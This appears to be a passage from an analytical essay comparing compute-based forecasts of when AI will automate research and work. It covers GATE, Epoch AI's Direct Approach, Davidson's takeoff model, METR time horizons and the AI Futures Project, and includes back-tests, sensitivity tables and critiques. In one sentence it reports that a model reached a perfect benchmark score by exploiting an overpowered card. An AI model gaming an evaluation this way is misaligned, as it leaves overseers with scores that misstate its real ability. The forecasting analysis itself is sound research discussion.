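Potlogea and Ho concluded that bottlenecks matter less than they had expected, but their test is less severe than it looks. The planner allows for the possibility that automation might stop at 30%, but the model's true curve always reaches 100%. The run therefore shows how much unfounded doubt slows investment, but not what happens if automation really does stop early. The wedge also applies only to research, so it leaves out the possibility that companies running AI compete away their profits and earn little from their chips, however useful the chips are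 to customers. However, Epoch AI points out that the wedge lowers the true payoff from research as well as the perceived one, which makes it harsher than a real spillover.

### What the world actually invests

Large cloud companies were on course for about $770 billion of capital spending in 2026, which implies about $450 billion in 2025 at growth of 70% a year. Even including the part that isn't for AI, this is 0.4% of world output in 2025 and 0.7% in 2026, while GATE's planner starts at 24%. The boom is large by ordinary standards. It has doubled computing infrastructure's share of American GDP, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. But the planner would have spent more than 50 times as much in 2025, or more than 30 times as much at 15% of output, the figure with the wedge and uncertainty.

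One explanation is that GATE overstates the returns. Its AI workers need no robots or other equipment, even for physical work, and Epoch AI gives this as one reason why the planner's immediate jump to investing about 20% of output is unrealistic. The planner also knows that the requirement is 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP, whereas a real investor's uncertainty about it spans 20 OOM or more. Finally, the planner counts benefits to everyone, while a pension fund considers only what it will be paid, which GATE cannot estimate because it has no prices, wages or interest rates.

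The other explanation is that the world invests too little. Potlogea and Ho lean cautiously towards this explanation and think the results should shift people at least somewhat towards it, although they can't say which of many possible causes explains the gap. They list fear of future regulation or taxes, uncertainty about the cost of automating physical work, and investors' habit of assuming that tomorrow will resemble today.

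The size of the gap is weak evidence for either explanation, because it depends so much on the formula for haste. The 55-fold difference between the planner's spending and actual spending is only a 3.4-fold difference in chips. The trend in actual spending is more informative. It has been rising quickly as AI proves useful, which is how investors would behave if they thought the returns might be very large but weren't sure.

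Golub's review adds a reason to doubt that closing the gap would be good. AI research can spread knowledge that its funders don't profit from, which by itself would lead to too little research. But it can also create dangers that its funders don't pay for, such as loss of control over weapons. GATE models only the knowledge spillovers. Golub did not think it obvious that the world does too little AI research, and thought slowing down might be better. Potlogea and Ho accept that these harms need to be weighed against the benefits.

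### Criticism from opposite sides

Golub recommended publication and described most of his criticisms as next steps. His main worry was that the model keeps ρ constant. AI that does routine work can make experienced staff more valuable, but the same AI might later manage or replace them. He thought that letting this relationship change over time could alter many of the model's qualitative results. He also asked for a clearer account of why larger models should need less compute per task, since their price per token is usually higher. He disliked the model's accumulation of "digital workers", arguing that people accumulate chips and algorithms and use them to start and stop workers as needed.

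Greenblatt's review argued that the paper was too conservative. He thought its assumptions amounted to ignoring AI that is faster or better than people, and called this fatal. In GATE, research progress depends on spending, so AI that becomes good at research speeds it up only by making the world richer. The model also sets aside no compute for experiments, which he believed used more compute than either training or useful work. The website's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his own median expectation, and as far as he could tell, no settings would reproduce his views.

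According to Potlogea and Ho, a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its own software by several orders of magnitude in a year, can happen in GATE only if the whole economy grows by more than 1,000% a year. Models of research automation that leave out the wider economy, such as the AI Futures Model, don't have this restriction.

Potlogea and Ho treat criticism from both sides as a reason to avoid extreme confidence in either direction. That is reasonable, but the errors don't necessarily cancel. The sceptics mostly think GATE turns automation into output too quickly, while Greenblatt thinks AI improves too slowly in the model. If both are right, GATE predicts automation too late and the economic boom too soon after it.

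## Why the models give different dates

The forecasts described so far range from 2027 to 2133. The table compares them, with requirements in FLOP wherever the model states one.

| Model | Year made | Milestone | Requirement | Growth in supply | Feedback from automation | Median date (10% to 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Approach (Epoch AI) | 2023 | Transformative AI | about 10³², after adjustments | about tenfold a year until spending nears its cap | none | 2029 (2025 to 2084) |
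| Liu | 2024 | AI whose papers pass for a scientist's | 4 × 10³⁴ | no technical progress; half of world output every year | none | 2133, no interval |
| Full Takeoff Model (Davidson) | 2023 | All cognitive tasks | 10³⁶ (2020 algorithms) | about 2.5-fold a year, then faster as investment rises | in output, chip research and software research | 2043 (2029 to 2100 or later) |
| GATE | 2025 | All tasks | 10³⁶·⁵ (2025 algorithms) | depends on investment, which the model calculates | through a richer economy | no median; most tasks within two decades |
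| Whitfill and colleagues | 2025 | One-month tasks, 50% success | a task length | close to the past rate until 2028, then slower | none | 2033 |
| Kwa (METR) | 2026 | 99% of AI research | a share of research automated | 13-fold a year, slowing after 2029 | in AI research | 2032, no interval |
| AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Automated Coder | mainly a coding uplift | similar to Kwa's after 2030 | in AI research | Kokotajlo: November 2027 (January 2027 to April 2030). Halstead: January 2029 (January 2027 to January 2050). Lifland: January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) |

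The requirements are hard to compare because they assume algorithms from different years. If algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year, Davidson's 10³⁶ becomes about 6 × 10³⁴ with 2023 algorithms, and GATE's figure becomes about 2 × 10³⁷. Both are still far above the Direct Approach's 10³².

Models can also disagree even when their dates match. The Direct Approach and Halstead both have a median of 2029, but the Direct Approach forecasts transformative AI, while Halstead forecasts an Automated Coder, which is a much easier milestone.

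### From 2133 to 2029

Epoch AI and Liu both used DeepMind's scaling law to estimate when a model's scientific writing would pass as human, and their dates are 104 years apart. The scaling law and the two inputs used with it, text length and the slowdown factor, account for almost none of the difference.

Epoch AI's median text length is about 21,000 tokens, 4.4 times Liu's 4,800, which raises the required compute about 15,000-fold. Its median slowdown is 53, compared with Liu's 10, which lowers the required compute about 50,000-fold. These two inputs affect the result only through the ratio of length to slowdown, which is about 400 for Epoch AI and 480 for Liu. Before any adjustments, Epoch AI's requirement is therefore about a third of Liu's, and both are around 10³⁴ FLOP. The similar results are a coincidence and don't confirm each other, because the two estimates of each input differ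 by a factor of four or five.

Epoch AI's update for the absence of transformative AI so far and its five-sevenths adjustment then bring its median down to roughly 10³².

The two models also assume very different budgets. Liu imagined the world spending half its output on a single training run until the run was paid for. The run would cost 200 years of present output, so this would take 110 years if output grew 2% a year. Epoch AI assumes that spending on one run grows 2.9-fold a year up to a cap of about $165 billion, which then rises with world output.

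The table below combines the two requirements with the two budgets. In cases where chips improve, FLOP per dollar rises 30% a year, and in cases where algorithms improve, they become 2.5 times better each year. These are single central values, so the results are rough.

| Requirement (FLOP) | What improves | Date with Liu's budget | Date with Epoch AI's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10³⁴ | nothing | 2133 | after 2700 |
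| 4 × 10³⁴ | chips | 2040 | 2070 |
| 4 × 10³⁴ | chips and algorithms | 2028 | 2034 |
| 10³² | nothing | 2023 | after 2400 |
| 10³² | chips | 2023 | 2049 |
| 10³² | chips and algorithms | 2023 | 2030 |

Liu's published date is at the top of his column, and the date at the bottom of Epoch AI's column is within a year of its published median. How much of the century-long gap each assumption explains depends on the starting assumptions. With Liu's budget, either technical progress or the lower requirement alone removes nearly all of the gap. With Epoch AI's budget, the lower requirement brings the date forward by only four years if technology improves, while assuming no technical progress delays the date by centuries.

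Liu's assumption that technology stays frozen also makes his forecast more sensitive to errors. Raising his low figure for GPT-4's training cost from $10 million to $50 million moves the forecast from 2133 to about 2210. If supply grew tenfold a year, the same fivefold change would move it by about eight months.

Neither date is quite a prediction. Liu meant 2133 as an argument against relying on scaling alone, and he thought simulating a whole human brain would probably take less time. Epoch AI says its results show what a well-informed extrapolation would predict, not its authors' overall view. The 2029 figure is still more useful because prices and algorithms have kept improving, but it depends on the unsupported five-sevenths adjustment.

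### Changing one input at a time

The other models differ in too many ways to compare this neatly, so it is more informative to change one input in a single model and see how far the date moves.

| Input | Model | Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone | Full Takeoff Model | all cognitive tasks → 20% of them | 2043 → 2038 |
| Requirement | Full Takeoff Model | median of 10³⁶ → 10³¹ FLOP | 2043 → 2033 |
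| Supply after 2028 | Whitfill and colleagues | past growth continues → growth slows | 2029 → 2033 |
| Feedback | Full Takeoff Model | AI helps early → no help until full automation | about six years later |
| Acceleration | AI Futures Model, time-horizon version | horizon speeds up strongly → it does not | 2028 → 2049 |

The choice of milestone explains little of the difference in dates, at least in Davidson's model. *Monte Carlo analysis* gives a median year of 2042.9 for AI that can do all research and development and 2043.3 for AI that can do all cognitive tasks, about five months later. If that is right, the milestone is not the main reason Kwa's date for AI research is 11 years earlier than Davidson's.

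The dates differ partly because the models assume different growth in supply, which starts at about 2.5-fold a year in Davidson's model and 13-fold in Kwa's. Under Epoch AI's supply projection, developers would meet Davidson's requirement, converted to 2023 algorithms, around 2034 without any help from AI. That is nine years before Davidson's own median. Similarly, Sarma and colleagues report that applying newer trends to the older compute-based models moves the central estimate from 2040 to around 2030.

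Feedback matters more when the requirement is high, because AI has longer to speed up its own development. This is one reason the gap between Davidson's earlier dates and Cotra's later ones grows as the requirement rises.

Acceleration has the largest effect in the table, but mainly in models that use time horizons. Kwa's model excludes it, and the AI Futures Project's uplift method depends on it much less. The 21-year range is therefore more a reason to distrust the time-horizon method than a measure of how uncertain the future is.

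### What moves the median and what widens the interval

An input shifts the median date if it affects a typical simulation before the milestone arrives. If it affects only simulations that already reach the milestone late, it mostly extends the late end of the interval.

Epoch AI's cap on spending, for example, has little effect on its 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, but much more on how the probability after 2050 is spread. The 80% range for the cap runs from about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion for one training run. If the requirement is 10³² FLOP, going from the low cap to the high one moves the date only from about 2031 to 2030, because spending has not had long to grow. If it is 10³⁸ FLOP, near the top of Epoch AI's range for the requirement, the date moves from about 2064 to 2047. Both of these later dates assume that algorithms stop improving once they are about 160,000 times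 better than at the start, the median limit in Epoch AI's equations.

The slowdown in compute growth around 2029 affects some forecasts more than others. It moves Whitfill and colleagues' median by four years but hardly affects Kokotajlo's forecast, because he gives a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030. Lifland's median is January 2030, so the slowdown mainly affects the part of his forecast from then to 2070.

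Uncertainty about an input can also widen the interval without moving the median. The Direct Approach calculates the logarithm of the compute requirement by adding terms for text length and slowdown. If Epoch AI's staff had been twice as sure about the slowdown but kept the same central value, the median requirement before adjustments would not have changed, and the 80% interval would have shrunk from about 18 orders of magnitude to under 15. Better experiments on human judges would probably change the central value too, but nobody can say in which direction.

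In every model, the median date depends on the central estimate of the compute required, the current growth rate of supply, and any early feedback. Forecasters who disagree about the median should therefore debate these inputs, and consider the ultimate limits on spending and algorithms when discussing late dates.

### What agreement is worth

Expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all shifted towards earlier dates. This shared shift may be justified, but it is closer to one piece of evidence than to three, because the people behind these forecasts see the same new AI systems and read one another's work. Sarma and colleagues, by contrast, describe the three approaches as independent and say that the shift in all of them strengthens the signal.

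The compute-based models are even more closely related. Davidson and GATE both take their requirements from Cotra, and Davidson's report, like Cotra's, came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI wrote the code for Davidson's model, ran its simulations, and built GATE and the Direct Approach. Whitfill and colleagues and the AI Futures Project both rely on data from Epoch AI and METR.

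Kwa's compute projection approximates the AI Futures Model's after 2030, and he chose his parameter ranges by asking around and making educated guesses based on other forecasting models. He found that the AI Futures Model's results hold in a simpler model, which is useful but provides little evidence that the inputs the two models share are right. Sarma and colleagues note that nobody has independently and systematically replicated or stress-tested Cotra's or Davidson's model.

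Kokotajlo argued most directly that the methods agree, after his time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave almost the same date. He stressed that he had only guessed the inputs and had not worked out the dates in his head. A fourth check gave a similar answer. If the world is moving at 75% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, an Automated Coder arrives in mid-2027, and at 60% it arrives in early 2028.

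Kokotajlo is probably right that the match between his estimates deserves some weight, since the three methods use different measurements. But a forecaster who believes that AI is progressing quickly will tend to guess a high uplift today, a short doubling time and a low target for the time horizon, without calculating anything. Kokotajlo also helped write *AI 2027*, so the fourth check is not independent of him. His three answers nearly coincide, but the final medians of the project's three forecasters, who all used the same three methods, are more than two years apart. This suggests that the forecast depends more on the forecaster than on the method.

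A standard formula shows how much shared errors matter. If each of n methods has a typical error of σ years, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the typical error of their average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

If three methods are each typically off by two years and their errors are independent, their average is typically off by about 1.2 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is off by about 1.9 years, which is barely better than a single method. Nobody has measured the correlation for these forecasts, but it is unlikely to be close to zero because they share so many inputs.

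The dates vary more across a wider range of methods. In January 2023, Epoch AI published a literature review that separated models based on the details of AI progress, such as Cotra's, from models based on historical patterns. Cotra's median was 2052, while all three models based on historical patterns had medians after 2100. Judgement-based forecasts were mostly earlier, and the review's weighted average of them had a median of 2045, compared with 2089 for the models. Epoch AI warned that these averages depended heavily on the weights and even more on how it combined the forecasts. The forecasts also concerned slightly different milestones.

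The judgement-based forecasts relied partly on the models, so they were not a separate check on them. One was Cotra's updated estimate of 2040, which she derived from her own model, so the review included her work twice. Another came from Holden Karnofsky, who drew on several of the models in the review.

Davidson wrote one of the review's historical models as well as the Full Takeoff Model. His historical model estimates the chance of success in any given year from the effort so far and the lack of success, without considering how AI works. It gives a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2100, while the Full Takeoff Model gives an 89% chance of full automation by then. The same person can therefore get very different answers depending on whether the model counts compute, and agreement among models that all count it cannot show whether they should.

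## What compute-based forecasts may leave out

Compute-based forecasts assume that the other inputs to AI progress either keep pace with compute or matter less. Barnett defended this assumption in Epoch AI's 2023 framework article. He expected developers to run short of compute before data, because a training run with a hundred times the compute needs only about ten times the text. He also suspected that algorithmic progress depends on compute, though he called this conclusion speculative. Better algorithms have contributed about as much as better hardware to progress in chess engines and in programs that solve scheduling and logic problems. This would be an odd coincidence if algorithmic progress were unrelated to hardware, but it makes sense if some methods work only at large scale or if researchers need compute to test their ideas.

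Barnett also thought that ability could be predicted fairly well from scale. A single skill can appear suddenly as models grow, but a 2023 study by his colleague David Owen found that average scores over broad collections of tasks rose smoothly. Most jobs combine many skills, so Barnett expected AI's usefulness at work to rise smoothly too. Sarma and colleagues likewise think that trends in hardware and investment, and the regularity of scaling laws, have real predictive value.

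This is good evidence that a model trained with several times more compute will be better by roughly the expected amount. It is much weaker evidence about a model trained with ten thousand times more, or about the point on the curve where AI can do a whole job.

### Missing ideas

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated from the workings of the retina that the brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second. He predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010 and that human-level AI would arrive with them. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, uses this example in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) to argue that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power the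 job takes at each level of knowledge. Only the first can be graphed neatly, and Moravec predicted it almost exactly without learning anything about the other two.

Yudkowsky compares compute-based forecasting to searching for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect human-level AI in the year that computers could draw 20 watts. He would discard the median forecast and start again rather than widen the interval around it, because he thinks it came from bad reasoning.

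Yudkowsky's argument is strongest against compute requirements taken from biology, on which Davidson's model and GATE still rely. It is weaker against models that start from loss or time horizons, since researchers have measured how these change with compute, at least over a limited range. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) adds that no new paradigm has appeared since 2021 and that the scaling laws have mostly held. The article attributes Cotra's late date mainly to her estimate of algorithmic progress, which was about 30% a year, while later data gave about 200%. Yudkowsky was therefore right that knowledge would be hard to graph, though researchers did measure it roughly, and the correction fitted into the existing formula.

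Current methods might lack the ability to learn on the job. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tested leading models on Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game, which they played up to 30 times. The models had the rulebook, could keep notes, and were told to learn from their mistakes. Their scores stayed flat, far below an expert's 20 out of 21. They tried few of the 32 basic kinds of deck and kept making the same damaging tactical errors. Newer models scored higher than those of a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

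Epoch AI began comparing a model's score after ten games with its score when it could play only two. In July the difference was indistinguishable from zero or negative, but that result was out of date by October. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, practice then added 5 points to Claude Opus 5.5's score in one setting and 2 to 3 points to those of other leading models. An outside audit had also criticised the test for drawing out less learning than the models were capable of. Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which the researchers then banned.

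ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* supports the same conclusion with a different test. It compares Astra with people in unfamiliar interactive environments, where Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on the levels it completed. Nobody outside the companies knows whether more compute, better training or a new method produced these gains. Still, a list of things that today's models can't do is weak evidence that a new idea is needed, unless there is some reason larger versions couldn't learn to do them.

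Ideas do change the trend, though. An April 2026 study by Jean-Stanislas Denain and Alexander Barry, summarised on Epoch AI's *The future of AI* page, found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. Training a model to reason takes compute, but it also depended on a new idea.

A forecaster can allow for the possibility that an essential idea is missing by widening the late tail, as Cotra did when she gave 10% to requirements beyond every anchor. But new ideas could also bring the date forward, and Yudkowsky expected them to. Suppose that compute alone gives a 50% chance of success by 2050, and that each year from 2026 there is an independent 3% chance that someone finds a method that needs far less compute. The chance of success by 2050 is then 76%. If the compute forecast has its median in 2030 instead, the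 same 3% a year raises the chance by 2030 only from 50% to 56%. The possibility of such a method therefore shortens long forecasts considerably but barely changes short ones. A compute-based median is not a suitable forecast for anyone who thinks that current methods probably lack something essential.

### Data and practice tasks

Barnett's confidence about data mostly concerned text for pretraining. He cited an estimate that the internet held enough low-quality text to sustain the growth of training sets until at least 2030, and he thought synthetic text, images and video could extend the supply. He was less sure about individual tasks, since some essential ones may need examples that are scarce and expensive. More compute can make up for missing examples only if skills learned from ordinary data carry over to the task. He thought they mostly did for office work, because GPT-4 did well on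 many language tasks with little specific training, but the transfer from simulation to physical robots might be much harder.

The AI Futures Model has no separate term for data. In August 2026 Lifland pointed out that it implicitly assumes data improves in proportion to algorithms. He thought data could constrain progress more or less than this assumption implies, but guessed that modelling it would make the forecast dates a bit later, at least if developers can't fully rely on synthetic data.

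Kwa starts with effective compute growing 13-fold a year, including a factor of five from software. If better data accounts for half of the software gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, and then stops contributing, growth falls to about 5.8-fold a year. Closing a gap of five orders of magnitude would then take six and a half years instead of four and a half.

Nobody knows how much of the progress comes from better data and how much from better algorithms. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, propose training experiments that control the two separately. Earlier studies could only analyse published work, where researchers had often changed both. Until someone runs such experiments, a forecaster can include the split as an uncertain parameter. That parameter isn't enough for a task with no good data, which needs a separate forecast date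 because faster growth in compute doesn't bring it closer.

### Whether automated research can keep accelerating

Several models give early dates for human-level AI because they include AI helping to improve AI. How far this can go depends on what limits research once AI does all the thinking. Ho and Whitfill use the Jones model, which has the same form as Whitfill and colleagues' equation for algorithms but counts all research effort, F, instead of only experimental compute. The growth rate of A, the efficiency of AI software, is proportional to F^λ / A^β. If better software lets the same chips run proportionally more AI researchers, F rises in step with A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). Software progress then keeps accelerating if λ/β is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

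The evidence leaves both outcomes open. When Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting published papers, their central estimates came out above 1 for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, with wide uncertainty. They also used OpenAI's growth after 2022. Measured in natural logarithms, software improved by about 1.1 a year, research compute grew by 1.3 and staff by 0.85. Compute gets two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, so the ratio is

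$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} \approx \frac{1.1}{0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85} \approx 0.96$$

Neither measure is good. Paper counts miss ideas borrowed from other fields, and company figures miss academic research, which has probably grown more slowly. Including academic research would raise the ratio.

The problem is bigger if the number of AI researchers explodes while the stock of chips for experiments stays the same. In Ho and Whitfill's simplest version of this case, only labour, which makes up a third of the inputs, is growing. This cuts every estimate of the ratio to a third of its value and puts them all below 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* replies that better algorithms have historically also reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so a fixed stock of chips could run more and more of them.

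Davidson took up the same problem in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, using the type of production function from his takeoff model. If labour and compute start with equal weight, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress by at most 2 to the power −1/ρ. That is 4-fold if ρ is −0.5, about 30-fold if ρ is −0.2, and about 1,000-fold if ρ is −0.1. Nobody has a good estimate of ρ. A commenter on the post argued that the ratio of researchers to compute has changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. Davidson found this compelling against his simple version and moved his estimate of ρ closer to zero. He thought the argument was weaker if the scarce input is experiments nearly as large as the leading models.

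*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) describes a limit that would remain even with plenty of chips. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test each improvement, and some steps must wait for others. Davidson accounts for the inefficiency of parallel work by raising effort to the power of 0.7, but this puts no ceiling on the speed of progress, so a millionfold increase in effort still speeds it up 16,000-fold.

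Trammell adds a cap on how much research effort people and AI can use at once. The cap rises as the tools for dividing and recombining work improve. If it rises as fast as the effort, growth explodes as in earlier models. If it rises more slowly than the effort but faster than the technology, growth still explodes, but later. If it rises only fast enough to sustain steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell also lists ways AI could speed up research without adding researchers, such as better judgement about which experiments to run.

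Trammell suggests measuring the cap by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed problem, such as making NanoGPT train faster, and seeing when extra agents mostly duplicate work. METR found that ten cheap runs on that problem don't beat a person with the combined budget, which is some evidence that this may happen with few agents, at least if they don't coordinate.

Limits on experiments and on dividing work lengthen the time between automating research and building AI that greatly surpasses people. They matter less for the date of an Automated Coder, and they make no difference to the Direct Approach, which has no feedback loop for them to slow. Forecasters can add these limits as parameters. In August 2026, Halstead set a minimum of six months, in one simulation in four, between the Automated Coder and AI that is at least as good as top experts at virtually every cognitive task.

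### Deployment

Companies may not hand work over to AI as soon as AI can do it. Barnett defines transformative AI by its effects. It arrives in the first year when world output or energy use is more than 30% above its previous peak, or when fewer than a billion people remain alive. He defines the compute requirement as the size of the largest training run in the year before.

If a forecast measures the compute requirement by the largest training run in the year before the transformation, slow adoption will look like a high requirement. If training compute grows fivefold a year and companies take three years to put a system to use, that run will be 25 times bigger than the one that produced the system. Barnett expected adoption to take more than a year, and noted that a chip factory takes about three years to build. In 2023 he thought transformative AI would probably arrive within 15 years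 if nothing delayed it. After he allowed for regulation, other delays and errors in his model, his median was about 20 years.

A separate parameter for the delay would be clearer, but there is little evidence to base it on. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers' median date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier between surveys a year apart, while their median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved only 13 years earlier. Tests of ability are not enough to estimate the delay either, since the models that scored highest on Epoch AI's capability index still fell short of Epoch's standard for employees.

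Accounting for deployment time pushes back forecasts of transformative AI but barely affects forecasts of automated AI research, because AI companies can use their own systems for coding and research without waiting for customers. Slow adoption could also delay advances in AI capabilities, because customers' payments help fund the next round of chips.

### Compute as a by-product of progress

Compute and ability have risen together, but this may be partly because good models attract money for more compute. Anthropic's compute spending, for example, has risen alongside fast-growing sales. If so, a forecaster who attributes the whole rise in ability to compute would overstate the effect of compute.

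Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a very large data centre takes one to three years to build, so companies order much of their compute before they have the models that will run on it. This is some evidence that compute drives progress, but companies might order it because their researchers have promising ideas, which would then explain part of the progress. Scaling-law studies give better evidence because they change the size of a model and keep its algorithms the same. They show that extra compute lowers prediction error, but they can't measure how much compute contributes to the discovery of better algorithms. Barnett's argument from chess and scheduling programs doesn't settle that, because growing interest in a field could bring both faster machines and more researchers.

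A model that overstates compute's contribution to progress can forecast a date that is too early or too late, depending on how it expects spending to change. If compute keeps growing at its past rate, the overstatement doesn't affect the date, because the past trend already includes the other causes of progress. If spending slows, the model predicts too long a delay. In Whitfill and colleagues' forecast, halving the growth of compute lengthens the doubling time of time horizons from 7 months to 14. If 40% of the growth in horizons would have happened anyway, the doubling time rises only to 10 months, and their four-year delay for one-month tasks shrinks to less than two years. If spending accelerates, as it does in Davidson's model after investors recognize AI's potential, the extra money buys less progress than the model predicts.

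Ho and Whitfill suggest giving randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and comparing how much they improve the software. This would provide the missing parameter, the share of progress that doesn't depend on compute. Without it, a forecaster can still extend the trend but has little basis for predicting the effect of a sudden change in spending. Even if the experiment succeeds, its results might not apply to the largest models, because testing an improvement at full scale takes as much compute as a frontier training run, and few organisations have that much.

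## Checking the forecasts against recent AI systems

To back-test a compute-based model, a forecaster enters the effective compute of an existing AI system and compares the abilities the model predicts with those the system has. If developers reached that level of compute earlier or later than projected, the model's estimate of compute supply is wrong. If it projected the compute correctly but not the abilities, the error is in its estimate of how much compute those abilities require. Sometimes the mismatch comes from the choice of milestone, because the tasks researchers can measure differ from the ones the forecast is about.

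Moravec forecast the supply of compute almost exactly but got the requirement wrong, whereas Cotra's main error was in the supply. She assumed that algorithms improve about 30% a year, while later data cited by Astral Codex Ten put the rate near 200%. From 2020 to 2026, these rates give gains of about 5-fold and 730-fold, so her projection of effective compute was about 150 times too low by 2026. At the faster rate, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, or 70 times the median requirement of her lifetime anchor. Yet no TAI has appeared, which supports her decision to give that anchor only 5% of the weight.

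### What the Direct Approach implied

The table uses the Direct Approach's formula to estimate the length of text that recent models should be able to pass off as human, if the judge stops once the odds reach 10 to 1. Grok-3 passed 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute in early 2025, and the largest training runs of late 2026 are probably above 10²⁷.

| Training compute and slowdown factor | DeepMind's constants | Refitted constants |
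|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP, slowdown 10 | 210 tokens | 370 tokens |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, slowdown 53 | 1,100 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
| 10²⁷ FLOP, slowdown 10 | 300 tokens | 560 tokens |
| 10²⁷ FLOP, slowdown 53 | 1,600 tokens | 3,000 tokens |

A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP should therefore be able to write text that passes as human for between 370 tokens (a long paragraph) and 2,000 tokens (a third of a scientific paper). Nobody has run the reading experiment that would check this, and the published Turing tests are too short and too sensitive to a model's instructions to distinguish between these two lengths.

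Work that AI has completed gives a rougher check. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt had agents work on two large software projects. He judged that they did 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work after he spent an hour or two writing guidance. A program of that size is probably longer than 100,000 tokens, and the Direct Approach's upper bound on the compute needed to pass as human at that length is 10⁴⁰ FLOP or more. For software that is easy to check, the bound is therefore more than ten orders of magnitude too high. Epoch AI's five-sevenths adjustment lowers it only to about 10³⁶. This doesn't refute the method, since Greenblatt found the code quality low and an expert could probably have told it from a good engineer's. But it shows that an upper bound gives little information about when AI will be able to do such work.

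The absence of TAI is also weak evidence, because Epoch AI's model gave only a 10% chance of TAI by 2025. The model's Poisson update lowers the probability of each compute requirement as larger runs fail to produce TAI. The following figures assume that the largest runs used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024, 10²⁶ in 2025 and 10²⁷ in 2026, and that algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year from 2023. A requirement of 10²⁸ FLOP keeps 16% of the probability it had after Epoch AI's original update, one of 10³⁰ keeps 63%, and one of 10³² keeps 89%. On these assumptions, three years of much larger runs have nearly ruled out the lowest requirements but barely changed the probability of those near the model's median.

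### Whether AI can do a fifth of cognitive tasks

Davidson's best-guess schedule puts the first automated task at 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 algorithms and 20% of cognitive tasks at 10³². If algorithms double in efficiency every two and a half years, as he assumed, a run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the end of 2026 is equivalent to only about 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The schedule then implies that AI can't yet do any tasks, which is plainly wrong. If efficiency instead triples every year, the same run is equivalent to slightly more than 10³⁰ FLOP, and AI should just be starting on its first tasks.

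AI companies' own records suggest that AI is further along than that in at least one field. OpenAI estimated that agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve its models. Davidson's best guess for the supply of compute was too low, and his requirement for the earliest tasks was probably too high.

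The claim that AI does 20% of all cognitive tasks is much harder to support. The world has about 30 million software engineers. If they earn $50,000 a year on average, their pay comes to $1.5 trillion, about 3% of what all workers earn. Automating every software job would therefore leave AI far short of 20%, and its skill with software carries over unevenly to other tasks. A researcher who worked on METR's time-horizon paper wrote in a METR post that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but that horizons for tasks that involve looking at a screen were 40 to 100 times shorter.

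Revenue supports the same conclusion, though it lags behind ability. By August 2026 the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had only just passed $100 billion a year, the top of the range that Davidson took as a sign of less than 1% automation. World economic growth responds too late to be a useful measure. Automation is probably past 1% and well short of 20%, but nobody has measured it more precisely.

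### How reliable the time horizons are

Horizon-based models have made the clearest predictions, and so far horizons have grown faster than the original trend. METR's first paper, in March 2025, found that horizons doubled every six to seven months and projected that AI would be able to do one-month tasks (167 working hours) in 2030. According to METR, horizons grew about sixfold over the next nine months, compared with 2.4-fold if they had doubled every seven months.

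Some of that growth depends on how METR measures. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks, which lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which is within the earlier estimate's margin of error. In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

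After that correction Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes, but METR showed how much other reasonable choices would change that figure. No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, so little data constrains the curve for the best models. The curve is also sensitive to easy tasks. If Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon would have fallen to 9 hours, because the fitted curve would have been steeper. Many task lengths are estimates rather than recorded times, and about a fifth of the estimates are off by more than a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are probably shorter than listed, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

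The table shows what these choices do to a forecast of one-month tasks.

| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Months to one-month tasks, doubling every 4 months | Months to one-month tasks, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours | 15 | 27 |
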